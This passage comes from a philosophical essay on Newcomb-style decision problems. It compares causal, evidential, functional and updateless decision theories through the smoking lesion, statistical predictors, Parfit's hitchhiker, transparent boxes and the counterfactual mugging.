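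Levinstein and Soares draw the arrows by hand in the problems they discuss, because they think it is clear where the arrows should go. This is reasonable for Newcomb's problem, since they assume that the forecast depends in some way on the chooser's procedure. But a small change to the story can remove the arrow between the two. They describe a predictor who goes only by eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this has no reason to think the forecast depends on her procedure, so she takes both boxes.

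## The smoking lesion, and predictors that do not simulate anyone

Choices are correlated with many things they do not cause, and the three theories disagree about which of these correlations a person should act on. Followers of EDT act on all of them, and followers of CDT on none. Followers of FDT act on a correlation only if the correlated thing, such as a good predictor's forecast, depends on the output of their decision procedure. The usual test case is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

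Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Some people have a lesion in an artery that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer. Susan cannot find out or affect whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

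| | Susan escapes the cancer | Susan gets the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with good health in place of a full box. A follower of EDT also needs to know how common the lesion is among smokers and among abstainers, which the story leaves open. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have it. Abstainers then escape the cancer 89.2% of the time (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99), and smokers 10.8% of the time:

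V(abstaining) = 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000

V(smoking) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000

On these figures she abstains, just as she takes one box. She would abstain even if the lesion were more common among smokers by only slightly over a tenth of a percentage point. A follower of CDT uses the same probability of escaping the cancer for both acts, because smoking does not change it. Smoking therefore comes out $1,000 ahead, as two-boxing does.

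Almost everyone agrees with CDT that it is rational to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Neal is not aware of ever having come across anyone who disagrees. Two-boxers use this agreement to argue for taking both boxes, much as Nozick used the case of the son choosing a career. Gibbard and Harper held that a rational person must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain.

Fiona, who follows FDT, takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Unlike the predictor, the lesion contains no model of her decision procedure. When she supposes that her procedure returns "smoke", her chances of having the lesion and of getting cancer don't change.

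### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. Before the forecast, Carl, who follows CDT, should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to be bound to take one box, because he expects $990,000 if bound and $11,000 otherwise. But if someone offered to bind him not to smoke, before any cancer had spread, he would refuse even if the offer were free, because he would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving his health.

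So the two problems differ in a way that matters even to a follower of CDT, and two-boxers cannot simply argue from one to the other. But once the predictor has filled the boxes, a vow to take one box would cost Carl $1,000 and, like a vow not to smoke, gain him nothing. The test supports taking one box now only if a person should also act as she would earlier have bound herself to act, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe and Carl does not.

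### The tickle defence

Followers of EDT may be able to smoke too. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, so Susan will notice a craving for cigarettes, a "tickle", before she decides, and the craving is already evidence that she has the lesion. Suppose that 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Once Susan knows that she has the craving, her chance of escaping the cancer is 10.8% whatever she does. Abstaining is now worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so she smokes. Ellery Eells developed this reply, which philosophers call the tickle defence. It works whenever the hidden cause acts only through beliefs and desires that the person knows she has.

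Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that the tickle defence yields a version of EDT that smokes, though they add that this version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They still think the smoking lesion reveals a basic weakness in EDT, but they argue for this using other problems, where they say the defence does not help.

Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He doubts that the craving is why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke. He suspects that people reason causally about the case and that followers of EDT later found a non-causal justification. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, thinks the defence shows that someone who can feel the tickle is not in a situation that could decide between EDT and CDT. If he is right, a useful test needs a cause that the chooser cannot detect by examining her own wishes.

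### Forecasts from nationality

A predictor can fall somewhere between a lesion and a calculator working through the same sum. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that FDT handles these cases badly. Abram Demski, who had read a draft, replied at length in the comments.

Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor goes by nationality. Or the predictor might have seen what the chooser did on earlier occasions, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. The predictor doesn't run or represent the chooser's decision procedure in any of these cases. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance. On the natural reading of FDT, Fiona would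 treat all these forecasts as mere correlations and take both boxes. But the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for adopting FDT.

The nationality example supports the objection only if the chooser doesn't know how people like her tend to choose, or doesn't know which group she belongs to. As a commenter on the post noticed, an Englishwoman who knows that the predictor leaves the box empty for the English would take both boxes even if she followed EDT. If she lacks either piece of knowledge, her choice is evidence about the forecast, and followers of EDT take one box while Fiona apparently takes two.

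Demski has some sympathy with the objection, but he is not sure that one-boxing is right when the predictor uses such weak methods. He suggests that followers of FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That is fair, since the usual story gives only the predictor's accuracy. One-boxers also point out that they leave richer than two-boxers, and against a good statistical predictor Fiona would usually leave with $1,000. Like Carl, she would have to explain that no decision of hers could have put the million in the box.

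Demski also thinks that a forecast from nationality might depend on Fiona's procedure, though only weakly. Suppose she is Scottish and takes two boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots grew up with. If her reasoning had led her to take one box, theirs might have led them to do the same, which would have raised the proportion of one-boxers among Scots by up to ten percentage points. That could change the forecast if Scots were almost evenly divided, but not if 80% took both boxes. To use this idea, Fiona would have to estimate how many people reason as she does, and nobody has given her a method for doing so.

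### A small change that alters the advice

MacAskill next imagines a physical process, like the lesion, that both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in the opaque box. Fiona takes both boxes, since the process is not predicting anything. Now suppose that another agent examines the process, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer and fills her box. MacAskill presumes that Fiona will now take one box, but he sees no reason why routing the influence through an agent should matter so much, when the agent might barely understand what it was doing. One could also make the process itself gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch Fiona from two boxes to one.

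A MIRI staff member who edited "Cheating Death in Damascus" doubts that Fiona would change her mind when the agent is introduced. The process affects her decision and does not depend on it, so an agent who reads the process gives her no new reason to take one box. He and Demski also reply that sudden changes of advice are normal. A traveller choosing between two hotels will eventually switch if one keeps raising its price by a penny. CDT's advice can also change suddenly, because a slight change in the probability that one causal structure holds rather than another can change which act it recommends.

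However, the two hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches. If a process either counts as a model of Fiona's procedure or does not, one tiny change could take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better. If subjunctive dependence came in degrees, a tiny change would matter little, because the advantage of one-boxing would grow gradually from below zero to above it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the strength of the dependence to vary. But Levinstein and Soares admit they have no account of when two different procedures are similar enough, and without one Fiona cannot say how strong the dependence is for a process that only partly resembles her reasoning.

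### Whether two devices run the same procedure

MacAskill also denies that there is any fact about which procedure a device runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the foreign calculator works out the sum and displays its negative, which is a different function. If people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, both calculators compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical objects here, and that whether they compute the same function depends on how we interpret their displays. If the same is true of a person and the predictor's model of her, then Fiona should take one box under one interpretation and two under another.

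Another commenter replies that the two calculators correspond exactly, and that this is all Fiona needs. If a simulation of her answered in French, she would match "une boîte" with "one box". This reply seems to deal with the example, because reversing the signs does not weaken the connection between the calculators. Anyone who sees 7336 on the first display knows that the second shows −7336.

MacAskill also makes the more difficult point that many processes may count as running many procedures at once. Most accounts of computation in physical systems match physical states with steps of a calculation, and there are usually many ways to match them. If some part of the American economy happened to match Fiona's procedure, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice of boxes.

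Demski agrees that this is a big challenge and that a successful account would have to rule such cases out. He thinks other people need such an account too, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on what computations are going on inside it. He also points out that anyone who regards probabilities as subjective already accepts that a decision problem has no single correct description. Still, Fiona needs at least a rough idea of what computation is before she can draw her graph, while Carl can leave that question to philosophers of mind and decide about the boxes without it.

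### How to build a statistical predictor

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal, a statistician, disagrees, and describes a predictor that a rich and unscrupulous person could build today. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy, and predicts from how often people in each category take one box. Height could improve the predictions without affecting anyone's reasoning, simply because it is a clue to a person's sex.

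In one of Neal's examples, which uses made-up figures, people fall into two categories. The larger contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. In the smaller, 55% do. Out of 1,000 people, 40 in the larger category and 110 in the smaller one are therefore one-boxers. If the predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and two for everyone else, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To be equally accurate about both groups, it must also forecast one box for a random selection of about 14% of the larger category. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% accuracy at which followers of EDT start taking one box.

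The predictor cannot get its statistics just by asking people what they would do, because their answers may not match what they do when real money is at stake. Neal proposes that the experimenters deceive a sample of people by telling them that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy, and perhaps by bribing others to say that it predicted their choices correctly. The experimenters record what the sample does and check whether the results would allow predictions that accurate. If not, they start again with new people and a lower claimed accuracy. Once the claimed accuracy matches what the predictor can achieve, they can run the problem honestly.

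An experiment from 1992 suggests that a predictor might forecast people's choices in Newcomb's problem without simulating them. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their answers to earlier questions and predicted whether they would take one box or two. They also said that 92% of previous one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of two-boxers. No such program existed, and the stakes were about a dollar. In the experiment, 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures probably overstate how well the rule would work on new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 sets of answers.

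The chooser must also have reason to think that the accuracy applies to her. Neal shows that she does if she doesn't know her category, or if she knows it but has no information that distinguishes it from the others. Small departures from these conditions change her confidence only slightly. Suppose the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the chooser knows which of two categories she is in but has no idea how often its members take one box. If her category contains 80% of the population, she should be about 72% confident in the forecast, and if it contains the other 20%, about 63%. Her private knowledge is a bigger problem, because someone who thinks of an unusual argument for two boxes while deliberating may doubt that statistics about other people apply to her. Neal concedes that only a real trial could settle how often this would happen, but his argument requires only that we can imagine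 the predictor without magic.

### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal takes both boxes when the predictor works from statistics. To persuade one-boxers, he starts from the smoking lesion and changes it step by step.

Neal first removes the tickle. In his version, everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows that smoking does not cause cancer. The lesion affects people's decision procedures instead of their desires, so those who have it tend to reason their way to smoking, perhaps by following CDT. Ahmed thinks such a lesion absurd, because a realistic one would also cause smoking in people who had never heard that smoking was evidence of anything. Neal answers that we can imagine a society in which everybody has heard this. Eells objected that rational people would all use the same procedure, with or without a lesion. But Neal takes decades of disagreement about Newcomb's problem as evidence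 that many careful people get decision theory wrong, whichever side is right.

Susan now has no craving from which to infer her risk before she chooses, so EDT seems to require her to abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He asks us to imagine noticing that people who seem rational to us get cancer more often than people who seem irrational. Even then, he does not think we should try to stay healthy by making decisions we consider bad.

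He also asks whether Susan should pay a small fee to learn whether she has the lesion. A follower of CDT would not, since she will smoke either way. A follower of EDT apparently would pay, and then smoke either way. Ahmed has defended EDT against a similar argument about a genetic test in Newcomb's problem, saying that the person faces different problems before and after the test because her act stops being evidence once she knows the result. This is consistent, but she still pays for information so that she can do something she was already free to do.

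Neal's next case is what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take two. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and a woman there learns that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box. She considers the two equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that most others would too is

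(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes two boxes, the probability that her box is empty is 0.8. A follower of EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But the boxes here are either all full or all empty, and in both cases two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich only because they take their own choice as a sign of what the majority would do.

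Neal puts the prisoner's dilemma and the decision whether to vote in the same class. In one of his examples, a tolerant and conscientious voter supports a liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. She also believes that conscientious people tend to decide similarly about whether to vote, and that other people decide differently. Her voting would be evidence that conscientious people are turning out, which is bad news for her candidate. EDT therefore gives her a reason to stay at home, although her own vote could only help. A follower of CDT may also stay at home, but only because voting takes time and one vote rarely matters.

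Finally, Neal returns to individual forecasts by imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The Italians have read Dante and mostly eat spaghetti, while the Norwegians have read Ibsen and mostly do not. The predictor may have seen library records, church membership lists or bowling scores. A person choosing there has only a vague idea of what connects her choice with the forecast. Neal argues that if she knew every detail of the connection, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes that she should take both boxes even without knowing which one is real. He suspects that the number of possibilities confuses people who take one box.

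A committed follower of EDT can resist the last step as Ahmed does, by saying that learning the details would change the problem. In that respect, Neal's argument does not improve on the old dominance argument. But his example does weaken the intuitive appeal of one-boxing, because it is hard to feel that your choice settles what is in the box when the person who filled it had only a list of bowling scores. Followers of FDT who accept Demski's suggestion can agree with Neal about this town, unless they think many of its people share their decision procedure.

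### Near-perfect forecasts

Neal thinks statistics could never make a predictor right 99.99% of the time. Some people's decisions depend on whether a particular memory comes back to them, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure a person's brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and surroundings. No existing technology comes close to doing this. Quantum mechanics also rules out a perfect copy, although a less exact one might be good enough to predict most people.

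Neal assumes that a mind consists in what a brain does rather than what it is made of, so an accurate simulation of a person would itself be conscious. Suppose that Carl knows the predictor works this way. As he deliberates, he cannot tell whether he is the man in the room or the simulation. If he is the man, the predictor has already filled the boxes or left the opaque one empty, and taking one box costs him $1,000. If he is the simulation, his choice causes the predictor to put in the million or leave it out, so taking one box gains the man $1,000,000. Carl gives each possibility a probability of one half. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

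0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So Carl takes one box without abandoning CDT. But he must care what happens to the real Carl even if he is the simulation. Otherwise he would consider only the case in which he is real, and take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the two have almost the same thoughts and neither can be sure which he is. Neal accepts that one could deny this is still Newcomb's problem, because Carl is not certain that the predictor has acted before he chooses. But he thinks that, on this view, nobody can set up Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor.

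Carl's reasoning differs from treating himself and the simulation as one chooser. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and the man and each simulation can leave the decision to chance. Neal calculates that each of them should then take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. The real man occasionally picks up the extra $1,000, and the predictor still almost always predicts one box, because two simulations hardly ever choose both boxes at the same time. On average, he gains eight cents over always taking one box.

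According to Neal, Carl gives the right answer whether the predictor uses statistics or a conscious simulation, and FDT has no advantage in either case. But Carl and Fiona still disagree when the predictor uses an accurate model that is not conscious. Carl would know that he was not the model, and Neal would have him take both boxes, as with a predictor that uses statistics. Fiona would take one box, because the model represents her decision procedure whether or not it is conscious.

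## The desert driver, the transparent boxes and the coin toss

In all the problems so far, the chooser must act without knowing what the predictor foresaw. If she learns the prediction first, followers of CDT and EDT start to agree, and followers of FDT disagree with both. To defend their answer, followers of FDT have to evaluate policies instead of single acts, because a predictor may respond to what a person would do if she saw something that she never actually sees.

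### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who is stranded in a desert and cannot lie convincingly. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with numbers, in which a woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay after they arrive, but the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she has reached the city?

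Carl, who follows CDT, would not pay. He already has everything the driver could give him, and paying would cost him $1,000. Eve, who follows EDT, would not pay either, which is more surprising because she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In the desert, she would be glad to learn that she was going to pay, because people who will pay are nearly always rescued. In the city, she already knows that she has been rescued, so all she would learn from paying is that she is $1,000 poorer. Carl and Eve can both foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

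If the driver is equally good at recognising honest and dishonest promises, the expected payoffs are:

Someone who will pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Someone who will not: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

### The same payoffs in transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper had already described a Newcomb problem in which the chooser sees what is in both boxes before she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version from Drescher. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*, and otherwise leaves the second box empty. In this case, she sees that both boxes are full.

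The words in italics remove a difficulty that Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out in Gibbard and Harper's version. Someone might take both boxes if she saw the million and only the empty one if she did not. A predictor who forecasts how many boxes she will take is bound to be wrong, so their version has to exclude her. Drescher's predictor forecasts only what she would do if she saw the million, so there is always a correct forecast.

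This problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's:

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecast, gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Favourable forecast, keeps $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Unfavourable forecast | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each figure on the right is $1,001,000 more than the one beside it, assuming the chooser takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty. Adding the same sum to every outcome doesn't change what any of the three theories recommends.

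Even so, many people think the hitchhiker should pay and the chooser should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because they vividly picture a death in the first and a pile of money left behind in the second, and because refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

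But the moral difference might be a good reason to treat the cases differently. If the hitchhiker would give more than $1,000 to avoid breaking a promise, the table leaves out something she cares about, and even a follower of CDT in her position would pay. Schwarz similarly says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care about what happens to others, although it would still take both transparent boxes. The two problems match only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing except her life and her money, and it is less obvious that such a person should pay.

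### What Fiona calculates

Carl and Eve both discard the possibilities that their observation rules out. Having seen the million, each compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one.

Fiona, who follows FDT, uses her observation differently. Her graph has one variable for what her procedure returns if she sees a full box and another for what it returns if she sees an empty one. When she sees the million, she sets the first variable, but she calculates with the probabilities she had before she looked. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that the second one was empty.

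Suppose that her procedure returns "leave the $1,000" on seeing the million. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this, the box is full, and she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability q:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Now suppose that it returns "take both". With probability 0.01 the predictor gets this wrong and she leaves with $1,001,000. Otherwise she finds the box empty:

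0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The paper misprints the second total.) Leaving the $1,000 is better by $979,990 − $980q, which is at least $979,010 for any q. So Fiona takes only one box, even though she can see that both are full.

Setting q to 0 or 1 gives the value of each complete policy:

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
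| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

Carl and Eve follow the policy worth $11,000. Fiona follows the best policy, and here she can find it by considering one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses the whole policy at once, which they say matters in some problems with several agents.

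Fiona's second calculation is odd. It is supposed to evaluate taking both boxes when she sees the million, yet in the scenario she imagines, there is a 99% chance that she sees an empty box and never performs that act. Schwarz objects to this feature of FDT. He argues that Fiona cannot be asking what would happen if she performed the act, because in English it is trivially true that if someone were to do A, she would do A. He is right about the English, but the calculation makes sense as a way to evaluate part of a policy. A shop's money-back guarantee can attract customers even if nobody ever returns anything. Similarly, what Fiona would do on seeing the million affects her payoff even when she sees an empty box.

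### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for leaving the $1,000, one of which extends their argument from precommitment. With enough warning, Carl and Eve would both pay up to $979,010 for a binding commitment to leave it. Real precommitments take foresight and sometimes money, but Fiona gets the same benefit without either.

But Carl, as before, would accept the offer to be bound only if the predictor had not yet made the forecast, whereas Eve would accept it at any time before she looks. Meacham notes that she would accept even if the predictor had made the forecast before she was born, because being bound to take one box would still be good news about its contents.

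A defender of CDT can accept that binding is rational but deny that this shows anything about whether the later act is rational. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that a person who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational agent might therefore end up taking only one box, but she could not rationally *decide* to do so.

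She might bind herself in advance, in case she ever meets such a predictor, but Schwarz doubts that this would be wise without knowing more about the world. In Schwarz's example, "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the new problem, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. A commenter answers that people reward trustworthiness all the time, whereas demons of this kind are rare. This seems right about ordinary life, but it means that the value of the commitment depends on which predictors a person is likely to meet.

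Philosophers have also used binding to defend the standard theories. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine Satan offering a woman an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the others, accepting one more piece makes her better off. So she accepts them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece. She could avoid this by binding herself to stop after, say, a hundred pieces. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that she loses because she cannot bind herself, not because her decision theory is flawed.

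Meacham objects that this reply is about a different decision problem, one in which the person can bind herself. Someone heading for disaster would take no comfort from hearing that she would be fine in another situation. He grants that we shouldn't blame a theory for a disaster that every theory would lead to, but some rules would avoid this one without any binding.

### The argument from information

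Eve expects new information to make her worse off, which economists commonly say a fully rational agent should never expect. With a blindfold on, she would face the original Newcomb problem and take one box, expecting $990,000 if the predictor had foreseen all this. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look, even if the predictor had already filled the boxes.

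Meacham reports a similar case from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. If Eve bets on the Yankees, she wins $1 or loses $2, and if she bets on the Red Sox, she wins $2 or loses $1. Betting on the Yankees is therefore worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells Eve whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox either way, and over ten games she can expect to lose $7 instead of winning $7.

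Eve could reply, as Ahmed did about the genetic test, that she faces a different problem once she knows more, but she would still pay to stay ignorant. The argument doesn't work against Carl, who bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor tells him and takes both boxes whether or not he can see inside them. So it gives a follower of EDT a reason to consider policies, but a follower of CDT needs a different reason.

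### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Yudkowsky and Soares think both arguments are persuasive because of a simpler one, that people like Fiona get more of what they want. They argue that we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from her for fear that the correct theory would make her poor. They also find it suspicious that, by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce, accept this consequence.

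Parfit had already explained how one might accept it. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*. He held that a rational disposition does not make the acts it produces rational. On this view, the hitchhiker has good reason to become someone who will pay, but she acts irrationally if she then pays in the city.

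*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010), a LessWrong post, quotes people who came to reject this separation. One had taken Newcomb's problem as proof that irrationality is sometimes beneficial. He changed his mind when he asked which decision theory leads to the greatest payoff, instead of which decision pays best at the time.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) distinguishes two experiments. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it does not cause, people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If we vary the decision theory that people use before the predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends taking one box tend to leave with $1 million, and the others with $1,000. Greene prefers the second experiment, arguing that it is odd to count someone's rationality as an obstacle to her goals, alongside weakness,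 ignorance and bad luck.

Carl can accept both results and still point out, as Schwarz does, that "doing better" depends on whom we compare. Among people already looking at the million, followers of CDT leave with $1,001,000 and followers of FDT with $1,000,000, but among everyone who enters the room, followers of FDT do far better. We can't tell from the payoffs alone which comparison measures rationality. But Greene's experiment shows that Fiona's success is not simply a reward for being irrational, because the predictor responds to what people would do, whatever theory leads them to do it.

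Parfit had another case against the view that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. A man makes himself someone who ignores threats, so that people who know this don't threaten him. Then someone has a mental lapse and threatens him anyway, and ignoring the threat would be disastrous. A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* replies that the man should have acquired a more precise disposition to ignore all threats except those that obviously come from such lapses. Giving in to those threats would not encourage anyone else to threaten him.

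This seems a good answer to Parfit's example. It would not help someone looking at two full boxes, because the predictor forecasts her choice on seeing them. If she allowed herself an exception there, the predictor would probably have left the million out of the box.

### Intentions, plans and strategies

Other philosophers have tried to connect the later act with the earlier advantage. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a country may benefit from intending to retaliate even if it would have no reason to do so after an attack. Kavka thought that a rational person could not intend to drink the toxin, because drinking it would be irrational. In his view, the assessment of the act comes first and limits which intentions a rational person can form.

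David Gauthier reversed this order. His *constrained maximiser*, introduced in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), keeps a bargain that was in her interest to make, even when breaking it would be better for her at the moment. For Gauthier, a *disposition* is rational if it can be expected to serve a person at least as well as any other, and the acts that express a rational disposition are rational too. On his view, she should drink the toxin and pay the driver.

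Greene restates Gauthier's rule in terms of plans. If following a plan was best at some earlier time, a person should now do what the plan requires. The rule does not specify how much earlier, which matters in Newcomb's problem because planning to take one box is best before the predictor makes the forecast, and planning to take two is best afterwards.

Gauthier later weakened his view, holding that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. The hitchhiker still pays, because she would rather be alive and $1,000 poorer than still in the desert. But someone whose threat has failed to deter no longer has to carry it out, since she would have been better off never making it.

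Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* specifies the time by assessing plans that people have actually adopted. A resolute chooser works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution. She can pay the driver, because she hears the terms while she is still in the desert and can resolve to pay. If someone leads her into a room with two full transparent boxes and only then explains the rules, she has made no resolution, so she takes both. McClennen's theory can therefore give the two problems different answers even though their payoffs are identical. According to Bermúdez (2010), resolute choice seems compelling from one standpoint, but a person has to use it to guide her actions from a different one.

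Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* returns to dispositions and revises Gauthier's formulation. Fisher thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He defends his theory by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

Meacham's own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, assesses whole *policies*, which he calls comprehensive strategies. In his formula, CS is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem a person might face, ic is her initial credences (the degrees of belief she started with), and u(w) is the utility of a possible world w:

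CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

She should do whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present problem. This is what she would have bound herself to do, but she need not have bound herself, made a plan or even foreseen the problem. The colon leaves open whether strategies are connected with outcomes as in EDT or as in CDT. An agent who follows the evidential version takes only one box when both are transparent, which Meacham lists among that version's counterintuitive consequences.

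Greene finds a problem with the causal version. Suppose the predictor makes the forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. Committing to one-box is a good idea before then but a bad one afterwards. Someone who judges by her initial credences has set aside all her evidence, including evidence about the date, so she must estimate the probability that the forecast hasn't happened yet. If the predictor is nearly perfect, one-boxing is better only if that probability is above about 0.001, and it is hard to see how anyone could determine it. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this problem because it relies on the output of a decision procedure, not on where the chooser is in time.

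### The counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays is alive, and the chooser who leaves $1,000 behind has a million. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the person who pays gets nothing in return. A predictor known to be completely honest says that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had foreseen that you would pay on tails. You learn all this only after the toss, and you will never meet the predictor again.

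If you had known about the deal in advance, you could have bound yourself by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to someone else if you refused. Now it is too late for that, and paying gains you nothing. Carl refuses because paying will not cause anything good to happen, and Eve refuses because, once she knows that the coin came up tails, paying is only bad news. Gauthier's later test also allows a refusal, since someone who pays after tails is worse off than if she had never committed herself. Before the toss, however, being someone who would pay is worth

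0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

while being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. Nesov asked his readers whether giving up the $100 for a merely counterfactual benefit could count as winning.

Followers of updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, say that it does. A follower of UDT starts with the probabilities she held before she observed anything. She works out the expected payoff of every possible policy, including how predictors would respond to it, and picks the best. She then follows that policy whatever she observes. In Nesov's problem, she only has to choose whether to pay when asked after tails. Paying has an expected payoff of $4,950 and refusing has $0, so she pays. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, her decision can influence both the heads branch and the tails branch. Fiona also pays, because her formula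 does not discard the heads case either.

The name "updateless" can be misleading, because a follower of UDT does respond to evidence. The woman who leaves for the café at a quarter past five when it rains follows a policy that depends on the weather. Leaving at half past five whatever the weather would be a worse policy, because she would be late on wet days. In ordinary problems like this, choosing the best policy in advance leads to the same acts as updating one's beliefs and then choosing the best act. The two methods can lead to different acts when what a person would do on one observation affects what happens to her on another.

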